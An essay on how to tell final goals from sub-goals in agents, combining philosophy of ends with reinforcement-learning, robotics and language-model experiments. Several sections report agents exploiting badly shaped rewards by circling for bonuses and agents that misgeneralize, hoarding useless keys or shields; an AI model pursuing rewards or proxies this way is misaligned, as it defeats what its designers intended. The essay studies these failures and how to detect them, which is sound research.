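| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, minimally |

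Registering success only has to replace the fourth condition for having a goal, so an agent must still meet the other three. A thermostat would have a goal if registering success were enough, but it does poorly on commitment, which is one of those three.

Registering success therefore seems the best requirement for an agent that is already in use, because it can be tested without any training and doesn't depend on how the agent came about. But failing it shouldn't rule out a goal. The network in the fourth row might represent the open door and steer towards it without checking whether it has arrived, and the agent that shuts down at eleven never gets the chance to check. If an agent does have a learning signal that depends on the active goal, that is useful additional evidence.

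Finally, an agent with frozen parameters may still be able to learn if it has a memory. It can record that the key turns only when pushed in hard, and use this on its next attempt. The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe a later criterion of Butlin's, which requires an agent to be able to modify itself in response to information about its goals. Some systems meet this criterion through their memory alone. This matters for language models, whose parameters are usually frozen while people use them. To test whether a frozen agent still learns from success, a researcher can compare its second attempt at a goal when its memory of the first attempt is kept with its second attempt when that memory is erased.

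## What makes a goal final: the philosophical distinction

When the corridor agent sets off to fetch the key, holding the key can meet all four conditions as fully as having the door open. We therefore can't tell which goal is final by examining each one separately, because that depends on how the goals are related.

People seldom confuse means with ends in everyday life. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. According to the essay, people become confused when they discuss means and ends in the abstract.

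### Aristotle's chain of ends

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* with chains of goals. People make bridles for the sake of riding, and cavalry ride for the sake of the general's strategy, which aims at victory. In the second chapter he argues that we can't choose everything for the sake of something else. If we did, the chain would go on forever, and our desire would be "empty and vain".

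A little arithmetic shows what might be empty about it. Suppose an agent values each sub-goal at 0.9 times the value of the goal it serves, because means sometimes fail. A goal at the bottom of a chain with n links is then worth

0.9ⁿ × (value of the goal at the top)

If there is a limit to how much any goal can be worth, a goal's worth shrinks towards zero as the chain of goals gets longer, and in an endless chain every goal would be worth nothing.

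Aristotle's argument does not mention loops. They are more of a concern in a machine than endless chains, which a finite memory can't store. Suppose a robot charges its battery in order to patrol, and patrols in order to find chargers. By the same rule, each goal is worth 0.9 times the other, so charging is worth 0.81 times its own value, which is possible only if that value is zero. An agent that works out its goals' values in this way needs at least one goal whose value doesn't come from another. But a programmer could instead write two rules, one that starts a patrol whenever the battery is full and one that looks for a charger whenever it is low, and have each store the other's goal as its reason. The robot would then alternate between the two goals for as long as it lasted, and neither would be final.

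Even without loops, the argument doesn't prove that there is only one final goal. If every chain stops somewhere, it doesn't follow that they all stop in the same place, just as we all have mothers but not the same mother. In *Intention*, Anscombe accused Aristotle of this mistake. His defenders reply that he wrote only that *if* we want everything else for the sake of one end, that end must be the chief good. Either way, the corridor agent could want the door open and the lamp on without wanting either for the sake of the other.

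The argument also doesn't establish which goal is final or whether that goal is worth having. A researcher might find that an agent wants a key in order to open a door, and find no further reason. Opening the door may then be the final goal, or the agent may have a further goal that the probes can't detect.

Aristotle also recognised a mixed case. Later in the first book, he says that we choose honour, pleasure and understanding both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* similarly notes that one thing can have both instrumental and non-instrumental value. An agent might want the lamp on for its own sake and also because the light helps it find the key. If we define a final goal as one the agent doesn't hold for the sake of another, we leave out these mixed cases. For them, we can ask whether the agent would keep the goal if it no longer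 served any other.

### Final is not the same as intrinsic

Many writers use "intrinsic" to mean "final", and the Hong Kong page defines intrinsic value as non-instrumental value. In "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that this runs together two separate contrasts:

- **Final and instrumental** value differ in how we value a thing, either for its own sake or for what it leads to.
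- **Intrinsic and extrinsic** value differ in where a thing's goodness comes from, either the thing itself or some other source.

One of her examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan. Someone may value the pan partly for its own sake, but only if it is useful for cooking. It would be odd to call its value intrinsic, since that value depends on people and their kitchens.

Only the first contrast concerns goals. A robot could have lining up bottle caps as its final goal, but we couldn't learn whether a line of bottle caps is good in itself by examining the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* similarly distinguishes whether an agent has reason to hold an attitude from whether that attitude coheres with the agent's other attitudes. If the robot wants the caps in a line, knows that it has to open their box first, and makes no move to open it, then its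 attitudes don't cohere, even if it had no good reason to want the line.

A final goal can depend on something else without being pursued for the sake of it. Suppose the corridor agent wants the lamp on for its own sake, but only while someone is in the corridor. When the person leaves, the goal disappears, much as the goal of holding the key disappears once the agent no longer wants the door open. But the agent never wanted the lamp on as a means to having someone in the corridor, so the person's presence was a condition of the goal rather than a higher goal.

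### Means, parts, instances and useful adoptions

The key is a means to the open door because the agent expects the key to help cause the door to open. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish instrumental desires, such as the desire for the key, from realizer desires. Someone has a realizer desire for a thing because getting it would *count as* getting what they want, rather than lead to it. If the corridor agent's final goal is to have the lamp on and the door open, having the lamp on is part of that goal. If its final goal is to open any door in the building, opening this one is an instance.

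J. L. Ackrill had used the same idea in 1974 to make sense of Aristotle's mixed case. A golfer buys a club in order to play golf and only plays afterwards, whereas putting is part of playing. If pleasure and understanding are parts of a happy life, as putting is part of golf, we can choose them both for themselves and for the sake of happiness without contradiction.

A goal can also depend on another because *having* the first helps achieve the second. David Schmidtz's "Choosing Ends" (1994) asks how anyone could rationally choose a final end, when we normally choose things for what they are good for. His answer relies on what he called maieutic ends, after the Greek word for midwifery, which we achieve by coming to have other ends. For example, someone who wants a vocation may achieve this by coming to care about medicine. They adopted the new end in order to have a vocation, but they now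 pursue it for its own sake, as having a vocation requires.

Harry Frankfurt argued in "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992) that we need final ends because without them we would have no worthwhile work to do. We usually think that work is valuable because of the end it serves, but having the end is also valuable because it gives us that work. An end can therefore be useful to have without being a mere means.

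| How the lower goal depends on the higher one | Example | When it serves the higher goal |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Holding the key, for an open door | Later, if the key works |
| Part | Having the lamp on, for having the lamp on and the door open | As soon as the lamp is on, but incompletely |
| Instance | Opening this door, for opening any door | As soon as this door is open, and completely |
| Useful adoption | Stacking oranges, for learning to handle fruit | During the attempt, even if the stack falls over |

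The last row differs from the others because failure can serve the higher goal just as well as success. *Reaching* a sub-goal has to help the higher goal, so a goal adopted only because pursuing it is useful is not a sub-goal. It seems best to call such a goal final if the agent would keep pursuing it after the original reason for adopting it had gone. If the robot drops the oranges as soon as it can learn nothing more from them, its pursuit of them still depends on the need to learn, so the goal is not final by this test.

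While touching its chest is the self-touching robot's active goal, that goal is final, even though the robot may switch to another in the next trial. The choice looks like useful adoption because the robot's selector favours goals on which the robot has recently improved. But the improvement signal only causes the choice. Improvement is not a higher goal, because nothing in the robot represents it as a state to bring about.

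### Counting a means twice

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains the difference in terms of events linked by cause and effect. We can usually judge an event's terminal value by looking at that event alone, but its instrumental value depends on what follows. We therefore can't get a meaningful total by adding up all the instrumental values, because we may count the same value more than once.

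*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents a simple example in which a reward function mixes people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Even a slight mixture leads the agent to perform badly when judged by the final goals alone.

The corridor gives a rough idea of how this can happen. Suppose opening the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. Once the agent has picked up the key, it needs five more steps to open the door, so the key is worth 0.99⁵ = 0.95 as a means. Now suppose a designer who knows that the key matters adds a reward of 0.05 for picking it up. The agent can drop the key and pick it up again every two steps, and if it does this for ever, it earns

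0.05 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2.5

This is more than it could get from the door, so the best policy for this reward never opens it. Even a bonus of 0.02 would have the same effect. An agent that wanted the key only as a means of opening the door would pick it up once, because picking it up again wouldn't help.

### Needs, missions and goals in a robot

The purpose framework is an attempt to build these relations into robots. Its first version, *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, called the robot's internal representations of what people want "desires". The later version, retitled *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024), mostly calls them robot purposes and divides them into needs and missions. The designer builds in the needs, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot acquires missions while it is working,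 usually from its users.

Unlike either kind of purpose, a goal refers to a particular place, or domain. A robot works out its goals for each new domain from its purposes. In the framework's running example, a user wants a robot to sort fruit into different containers. In one domain the goal might be to have bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate, and in another to have apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

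The mathematics describes how the goals get their value. A function f turns what the robot observes into a more abstract description, and a utility function U scores that description. The purpose P is the set of all descriptions with a utility other than zero (negative utilities are for outcomes to avoid). The goal in a domain, and the utility of an observation o, are then

goal = {o : f(o) is in P}

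utility of o = U(f(o))

Suppose f gives 1 if all the fruit is in containers and no container holds more than one kind, and 0 otherwise. Let U(1) = 10 and U(0) = 0. These numbers are invented, but they show what the formulas imply:

| What the robot observes | f | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas in the basket, pineapples in the crate | 1 | 10 |
| Pineapples in the basket, bananas in the crate | 1 | 10 |
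| All the fruit in the basket | 0 | 0 |
| Apples in the pot, pears on the plate | 1 | 10 |
| A banana in the gripper, the rest still on the bench | 0 | 0 |

Someone assigns the value 10 once, and every goal inherits it. If the user stops caring about sorting and the robot sets U(1) to 0, then P is empty, and so is the goal in every domain. This dependence formalizes holding one goal for the sake of another.

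But only instances inherit utility. Holding the banana in the gripper has no utility, although the robot must pick it up to sort the fruit. The framework handles means in other ways. The robot can learn by trial and error which states are likely to lead to useful ones, and it can generate new missions to support its existing needs and missions. Baldassarre and colleagues also mention learning to open doors to get around a house.

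Inside the robot, the chain stops at a need or at a mission that the robot didn't create to support another. The designer may want a charged battery only because a robot with a flat one is useless, but that reason is the designer's. A goal can therefore be final for the robot and instrumental for the person who built it. A mission can also be final for the robot, even though the framework defines its utility by the utility of the matching human purpose. That definition takes the viewpoint of an outside observer who sees both. If the user loses interest in sorted fruit without saying so, a real robot will go on sorting until it finds out.

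The framework also allows a need to interact with users to acquire missions. This is close to what Schmidtz meant by a maieutic end, since the robot satisfies it by acquiring other ends. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a robot system with such a need. A language model questions the user until the user confirms that the model has understood the request. A second model then divides the request into weighted missions, and a third writes a drive for each mission, which is a formula for the mission's urgency. The drive should be zero only when the robot has accomplished the mission.

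Their own example shows how easily the difference between means and ends can get lost. The request was to put a red apple on the right side of a table and a green one on the left, and the system produced four missions:

| Mission | Weight |
|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 |

Holding an apple is only a means here, while each apple's final position is part of what the user wants. Yet all four are missions of the same type. The weights don't mark the difference either, because holding the green apple has a higher weight than getting the red one into place. The weights reflect the order of the task, because the model's instructions gave later steps higher weights.

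The drives don't show which missions are final either. Suppose the robot puts the red apple down at x = 0.7, where anything above 0.5 counts as the right side, and opens its gripper. The drive for the apple's position is max(0, 0.5 − 0.7) = 0. But the drive for holding the red apple rises from 0 to 1 as soon as the gripper opens, although there is no longer any reason to hold it. This may do no harm in practice, since the heavier missions for the green apple should take over. In a test with a different task, putting a cylinder in a box, the complete system consistently succeeded in three or four steps. Still, a researcher could not tell from this robot's list of missions which ones were final.

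A hypothetical scenario from Baldassarre and colleagues shows the opposite problem, in which a robot treats a useful means as a separate end. The robot has a mission to be near a smiling person during the day, with a priority of 10, and a built-in need to recharge, with a priority of 2. It multiplies the utility of each purpose by its priority and adds the results. The mission outweighs recharging so heavily that the robot risks running its battery flat. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and adds a penalty for approaching people at night, and the robot's behaviour improves.

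If the robot had also understood charging as a means to future visits, it would have had a strong reason to recharge even at 10 to 2, because it could not make visits with a flat battery. Giving the mission a higher priority would then have made charging more important, whereas raising the priority of one of two independent goals takes time and effort from the other.

### Are sub-goals a different kind of goal?

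In 2025 and 2026, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, disagreed about how deep the distinction goes. Some argued that sub-goals are different in kind from final goals because they come with unstated limits. An agent that wants the key only to open the door will avoid jamming the lock while getting the key, whereas an agent whose only final goal is the key wouldn't care about the lock. If several robots share a goal, each also has reason to put tools back where the others can find them and to tell them what it is doing. Proponents of this view hoped to build an AI system in which even the highest goals had these limits, so that it would be predictable and easy to correct.

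This explains well why agents pursue sub-goals with more restraint, but the restraint comes from the higher goal. If the goal of holding the key were copied into an agent with no interest in doors, that agent would have no reason to avoid damaging the lock. The restraint also extends only as far as the higher goal requires. Robots that cooperate in one warehouse may have no reason to be considerate to a competitor's robots or to the people next door. So a system probably could not keep the restraint without a higher goal.

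Others denied that any goal is final in a deep sense. On their view, goals differ only in which have power over others and in how easily the agent could replace them. They compared goals to genes. Some very old genes, such as those for chlorophyll, have hardly changed, and many later genes work only in combination with them. Evolution would not favor keeping the old genes if they could be replaced without breaking everything that depends on them, so the later genes don't exist for the sake of the old ones, even if it can look that way. Similarly, someone's early goals lead to strategies, the strategies become goals themselves, and these lead to further strategies.

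That is a better account of how goals change. People come to love work they took up for the money, and an organisation's departments can outlive the purpose it created them for. But not every sub-goal changes this way, since many people work for decades without growing to love their jobs. People can also come to love something the first time they try it, without ever having wanted it as a means.

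The more basic problem is that something can have power over a goal without being what the goal is for. A robot's low-battery alarm may be able to interrupt its fruit-sorting at any moment, but the robot doesn't sort fruit in order to charge its battery. What a goal is for affects which beliefs it depends on. If someone eats spinach only because they think it is healthy, evidence that it isn't should end the goal. If they simply like spinach, that evidence may give them a reason to eat less of it, but they will still like it.

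In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo suggests that people choose goals and plans to fit their conceptions of themselves, such as being a good person or a successful one, and constantly adjust their lives to maintain these identities. If so, the highest goals are states to maintain, and there may be no point at which they are complete. This would fit Aristotle's view of happiness as a way of living rather than something reached at the end. It could also make final goals hard to recognise, because Ngo thinks people may protect an identity by avoiding evidence against it. An observer might notice the avoidance without realising which goal it served.

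A reply to the power-based view was that the important difference is between managed and unmanaged goals. Suppose one process in an agent is trying to get caffeine and starts another to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and the first process settles for tea, the second has to stop pursuing coffee. The first process therefore manages the second, for example by limiting which options it can consider and keeping the ability to change it or shut it down. Management comes in degrees, though the proposal suggests that most cases fall near one end or the other. The alternative to management is trust, which means choosing a second process whose own values already lead it to cooperate.

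This view is the most useful of the three for someone examining a machine, because they can look for which parts can stop or rewrite which others. It also explains how a sub-goal could become independent if the process in charge of it lost the means to stop it. But being managed doesn't make a goal a sub-goal. The user in the battery scenario can rewrite the robot's mission at any time, yet that mission may still be final inside the robot. Conversely, a trusted process that nobody can interrupt may pursue coffee only because the agent as a whole needs caffeine, and drop that goal on its own when tea will do.

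## Testing whether a goal is a sub-goal

If an agent wants coffee only for the caffeine, it should lose interest in coffee when tea will do just as well, when it no longer needs caffeine, or when it learns that the coffee is decaffeinated. Each change removes a different part of the agent's reason for wanting coffee. A researcher can test other pairs of goals with similar changes, each of which should make the agent drop a sub-goal but not a final goal.

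### Three changes to the key and the door

Suppose the corridor agent has the goal of holding the key, and a researcher suspects it has this goal only as a means of opening the door.

| Change | In the corridor | If the key is a sub-goal | If the key is a final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer another route to the higher goal | Install a button that opens the door | The agent presses the button and leaves the key | The agent presses the button and fetches the key as well |
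| Remove the higher goal | Give the agent the lamp as its goal instead of the door | The agent ignores the key | The agent still fetches the key |
| Make the sub-goal useless | Change the lock, and let the agent find out that the key no longer turns it | The agent leaves the key and tries other ways to open the door | The agent still fetches the key |

The new route has to avoid the sub-goal. A spare key beside the door would not work, because an agent that picks it up still ends up holding a key. The agent also has to know that the button works. The researcher should install the button before the run starts, since some agents stick to a chosen means until the run ends.

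Removing the higher goal is easy if the agent receives it as an input. Otherwise, the researcher can edit the goal's representation or make the outcome worthless, as in the devaluation experiments with rats. Opening the door is a weaker test, because the agent may still want the key in case the door shuts again.

When the researcher makes the key useless, any higher goal remains. If the agent then leaves the key and tries the handle, opening the door was probably the higher goal. An agent that had merely lost interest in the key would have no reason to try the handle.

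An agent that wants both the key and the open door for their own sake may still press the button and skip the key if it has time for only one, so the researcher should allow enough time for both. The researcher can also lengthen the corridor and measure how far the agent will walk for the key. An agent that will walk up to 20 squares for a key that opens the door, but only 3 for one that doesn't, wants the key mainly as a means and a little for its own sake.

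### Where sub-goals come from

An agent with a world model can find sub-goals by planning backwards. The door opens if the key turns in the lock, and the key turns only if the agent has brought it there, so holding the key becomes a sub-goal. This sub-goal lasts only as long as the plan. If the agent plans again after learning about the button, its new plan doesn't have to include the key.

An agent can also store a routine for reaching a sub-goal. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such routines options. An option has three parts: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and an end condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, the agent can start an option called "open-the-door" whenever a door is present. The policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the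 option ends when the agent recognises that the door is open.

An option's end condition is not always a sub-goal, because an option can also end in failure. For example, an option for docking with a battery charger might stop when the robot has docked or when the charger is out of sight, but the robot is only trying to dock.

To train an option, a designer can assign a value to each state where it might end. For a "fetch the key" option, the value could be 1 if the agent ends with the key in hand and 0 otherwise. This value trains only the policy inside the option. The agent still chooses between options by the ordinary reward, so if only the door earns a reward, the agent has no reason to start "fetch the key" when the key won't help with the door. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this kind of training in a simulated set of rooms joined by hallways. The agent moved at random and learned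 how to reach each hallway, even though every ordinary reward was zero and it had no reason to go to any of them. They assumed that someone had supplied the sub-goals and left open where sub-goals come from.

Options can make a sub-goal look like a final goal for a while. If an agent always runs an option to its end, it will finish fetching the key even if someone installs the button when the agent is halfway there. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better by interrupting an option when it estimates that another has higher value. If an agent can't interrupt its options, the researcher should wait until it next chooses one before judging whether the goal is a sub-goal.

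### Robots that generate their own sub-goals

*Autonomous Generation of Sub-Goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds sub-goals in two ways. One is a learned form of planning backwards. The robot learns to recognise the situations in which a particular action leads to its goal. Once it recognises them reliably enough, reaching one of them becomes a new goal, and the robot starts learning what leads to it.

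The system can also link goals the robot already has. It compares the situations that count as reaching one goal with those from which the robot can reach another. If one set contains the other, the first goal becomes a sub-goal of the second. The robot's final task was to sort fruit into two baskets by weight, and it had earlier learned to activate a scale by putting fruit on it. The scale was active in every situation in which the robot could correctly accept or reject a fruit, so the system made activating the scale a sub-goal of sorting.

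The system blocks any link that would create a loop. It also keeps each sub-goal less active than the final goal, so that the robot will go straight for the final goal if it can skip a step. The designers therefore built in the response that the button is meant to reveal, but they don't report a test in which a shortcut appeared.

Fallas Hernández and colleagues compared three versions of the system in a simulator, with ten runs of 750 trials each. Once performance settled, the full system took about 5 steps per trial. The version that only worked backwards took about 11, and a version rewarded for every useful action took 4.

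The version that only worked backwards also shows that a goal can help an agent achieve another goal without being held for that purpose. All the robots set themselves the goal of repeating any unexpected effect, such as activating the scale, until they had learned how to do it. While the scale goal was active, the robot more often had a weighed fruit, which helped it with sorting. Around trial 375, the robot had learned to activate the scale, so it dropped the goal, and its sorting got worse. Nothing in this version connected the scale with sorting, whereas in the full system the link from the sorting goal kept the scale goal active.

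Romero and colleagues gave their robot arm a different way to build chains of goals, using H-GRAIL, a hierarchical version of GRAIL. One component selects a goal, and another learns by trial and error which other goals the robot has to reach first. The arm worked at a table with buttons, boxes and a red cylinder, and could discover six goals, such as pressing the green button or putting the cylinder in the square box. It had up to eight trials to reach each selected goal, with one sub-goal per trial. The researchers ran the experiment ten times, with 1,500 selected goals in each run. Halfway through each run, they removed one button and added a box, which changed how the goals depended on one another. H-GRAIL learned its goals faster than two simplified versions and adapted better to the change.

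Any of H-GRAIL's goals can serve as a sub-goal of another. Grasping the cylinder is a final goal when the robot selects it in its own right, and a sub-goal when the robot grasps the cylinder to put it in a box. A researcher who pooled these cases might think the goal was mixed, although in each case it was clearly either a final goal or a sub-goal.

### How a bonus can turn a means into an end

When a reward is hard to reach, designers often add bonuses for useful steps, a technique called reward shaping. A badly chosen bonus can make a step worth taking for its own sake, as the earlier bonus for picking up the key did.

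Suppose an agent starts at A and can walk to B, from which it can either return to A or leave through a door. Leaving B for the door pays 4 and ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 1 every time the agent enters B, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The agent's main choices are then worth:

- **Circling between A and B for ever:** 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26
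- **Going on to the door:** 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

So the best policy is to circle. Without the bonus, circling would be worth nothing and the door 3.6.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea for the simple case in which delay doesn't matter: the bonuses along any path that returns to its starting point must add up to zero. With a discount of 0.9, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

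bonus = 0.9 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If B has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0, entering B pays 0.9 and leaving it costs 1. The two choices are now worth:

- **Circling:** 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for each lap
- **Going on to the door:** 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.6

The agent goes to the door, and the total is the same as without the bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

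Agents do exploit such loops. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who tries to beat the previous day's time to stay motivated for a marathon. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best strategy is to alternate forever between improving and slipping back.

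If the higher goal is removed, so the door no longer gives a reward, entering B is still worth up to 5.26 with the simple bonus. With the potential-based bonus, the agent loses whatever it gained by entering B when it leaves. If it stays, it loses 0.1 per step, which adds up to the same loss in the long run. So training with the simple bonus encourages the agent to treat B as an end in itself.

A bonus based on potentials can still have a temporary effect. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it leads to the same updates as giving the agent no bonus but starting its value estimates at the potentials. The bonus therefore acts like an initial guess that B is promising. An agent in training might keep going to B until it had corrected that guess, even if the door gave no reward.

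### Agents that keep collecting useless things

An agent can also come to treat a means as an end even when the reward is correct, if the means was useful throughout training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and the delay reduced the value of its reward.

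This applies the third manipulation to the surplus keys. Collecting extra keys isn't always a mistake, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, accept that a short detour for more keys can be sensible. The clearest evidence that collecting keys is more than a sub-goal would come from an agent that went to fetch another key when it already had one for every chest still shut.

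*Goal Misgeneralization* reports a similar experiment with shields. An agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and if a monster ran into an agent with a shield, both monster and shield disappeared. An agent that had trained only on short episodes went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples as a result. Another agent had trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. (A language-model agent tested by Arghal and colleagues also sometimes picked up a key that it had no use for.)

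Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest why training may not correct such behaviour. If the total reward in a maze is always between 0 and 1, and surplus keys occur in one training maze out of a thousand, an agent that behaves badly only in those mazes loses at most 0.001 reward on average. A training method that stops slightly short of the best policy may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

They propose training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. As long as the agent wastes time on surplus keys, training will keep using mazes that contain them. They prove that this method prevents the problem if the training comes close enough to its own optimum. In their experiments, existing versions of the method did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. A researcher can choose test situations in the same way, by looking for cases where pursuing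 the suspected sub-goal would most set back the higher goal.

In the experiment with keys, the agent found keys in mazes it had not seen before, so it wasn't repeating a fixed sequence of movements. But like the CoinRun agent, it might have followed a simple rule, such as "go to the nearest key in view", without representing any future state. The experiment shows that the agent had come to pursue keys whether or not they were useful, but not that keys met the four conditions for a goal.

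### Motives that outlive their origins

Psychologists had discussed the same pattern in people much earlier. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. For example, a man who went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after he has become a wealthy banker, and a miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding long after he needs to.

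In both examples, the higher goal is gone but the person still pursues what used to be a means to it, as we'd expect of a final goal under the second manipulation. But the former means may still serve another higher goal. The sailor may have gone to sea for company and adventure as well as wages, and the miser may still be afraid of becoming poor again.

Much of Allport's experimental evidence could equally be evidence of habit. Rats trained to take a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time even after they had learned a short, easy one. The long path would count as a final goal by the first manipulation, but much more plausibly the rats were used to it. Allport also mentions a mollusc that burrows in time with the tide and keeps doing so for several days in a laboratory without tides. It would be strange to say that the mollusc had come to value burrowing for its own sake.

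The psychologist William McDougall objected that if means could turn into ends, our best-practised skills should motivate us most, yet we don't usually walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that an activity motivates us only while we are still mastering it. Small children, for example, like to practise dressing themselves. Interests such as science or a craft last, in his view, because nobody finishes them. The self-touching robot similarly favours goals on which it is still improving. Allport's reply is a little too convenient, since we could describe almost any lasting interest as unfinished. Still, his distinction between an automatic habit and a motive that overcomes obstacles is useful for testing machines.

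### Values that have not caught up

An agent may also keep pursuing a sub-goal because it hasn't yet learned that the sub-goal is useless. Molinaro and Collins describe how a learning agent can store a value for states that have often preceded success, and so come to prefer those states. Because the agent can use the stored value without working out what the state is good for, the value can be out of date.

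Suppose an agent picks up a key and then opens a door, which gives it a reward of 1. It has learned that opening the door is worth 1, and that picking up the key is worth 0.9 because of the delay. Then the door stops giving a reward. On each run, the agent moves its estimate for the key halfway towards 0.9 times its estimate for the door, then moves its estimate for the door halfway towards 0. The last column of the table shows a second agent that also gets a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key.

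| Runs since the door stopped paying | Value of the key if it is only a means | Value if the key also pays 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The first run doesn't change the key's value to the agent, because the agent picks it up before discovering that the door is worthless. If both agents could instead do something worth 0.1, they would still choose the key for the first six runs. After that, only the first agent would give up the key. A researcher who stopped after three runs would wrongly conclude that the key was a final goal for both.

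If developers have frozen the first agent, its value for the key stays at 0.90 however long the researcher waits. The researcher can copy the agent, switch learning back on in the copy and let the values settle, which would show where the value came from. But while the original is frozen, its value for the key depends on the door only historically, in Allport's sense, and the key works as a final goal.

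### Why one test is seldom enough

If the researcher changes the lock and the agent still fetches the key, at least five explanations are possible, and each requires a different check.

| Possible explanation | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of movement | Move the key, or block the usual path | The agent repeats the old movements or gets stuck |
| An unfinished routine | Let the routine end, then start a new run | The agent no longer fetches the key |
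| Slow updating | Allow many more runs with learning switched on | The agent gradually stops fetching the key |
| Another higher goal | Remove the other use of the key, such as a cupboard that it opens | The agent stops fetching the key |
| A new final goal | All of the above | The agent keeps fetching the key, by new routes if necessary |

The checks can also interfere with one another. If the researcher leaves learning on while moving the key, the agent may search flexibly for only a few runs before it learns a habit for the new position. It is better to run each check on a fresh copy of the agent.

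Some cases fall between a habit and a goal. According to Molinaro and Collins, people and other agents may learn to select goals much as they learn to select actions. An agent might therefore adopt the goal of holding a key out of habit whenever it sees one, then pursue it flexibly, finding a way round any obstacle. It would pass the check for a habit of movement. Under the definition used here, its goal would be final while active, since the agent wouldn't be pursuing it for the sake of anything else. But hiding the key might be enough to stop this agent from adopting the goal, whereas it wouldn't stop an agent that goes looking for keys.

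The hardest explanation to exclude is usually that the key serves some other higher goal, because a researcher can remove only the uses of the key that they have thought of. An agent might want the key for a cupboard in another building, or because people let it into more rooms when it carries a key. Recording the agent's internal activity can narrow the search. If a representation of the cupboard becomes active whenever the agent sets off for the key, the researcher can edit that representation and see whether the agent still goes.

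## Applying the tests to language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A program can turn it into an agent by describing a situation in words, prompting the model for an action, carrying out that action and describing the new situation. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model controlled the corridor agent, "open the door" might appear in the program's text, in the model's reasoning and in the network's internal activity at the same time.

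### Four places where a goal could be

A language-model agent's goal could be in several places. It could be in the instructions, meaning all the text that the program supplies, including any notes it has stored from earlier. It could also be in the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts, or in the internal activity, meaning the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Training may also have left dispositions in the model's parameters. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about video games might tend to collect keys even if nobody has mentioned them.

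Whether an instruction is inside the agent depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, an instruction is an input, like the sign that showed the corridor agent which goal to pursue. If the agent also includes the program around the model, the instruction is in the agent's memory, and the model is the part that uses it. Either boundary is reasonable, but a researcher has to choose one before running the checks. A sentence in a file can be a goal under the wider boundary, but under the narrower one the model has to form its own representation of the outcome the sentence describes.

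### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it grids drawn in text, with symbols for the walls, the agent and a target square. They told it to reach the target in as few steps as possible, and it replied with one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the agent had ten runs on each.

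The agent did worse on harder grids. The share of its moves that were on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the most maze-like grids. The researchers also rotated and mirrored the grids, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the target. None of this made a significant difference, so the agent wasn't following a rule like the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right. These results support attributing the goal of reaching the target to the agent, but they don't show where in the agent that goal is.

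Other grids contained a key, which the agent picked up automatically by stepping on its square.

| Layout | Is the key useful? | Runs in which the agent took the key | Runs in which it reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the route | Yes | 100% | 100% |
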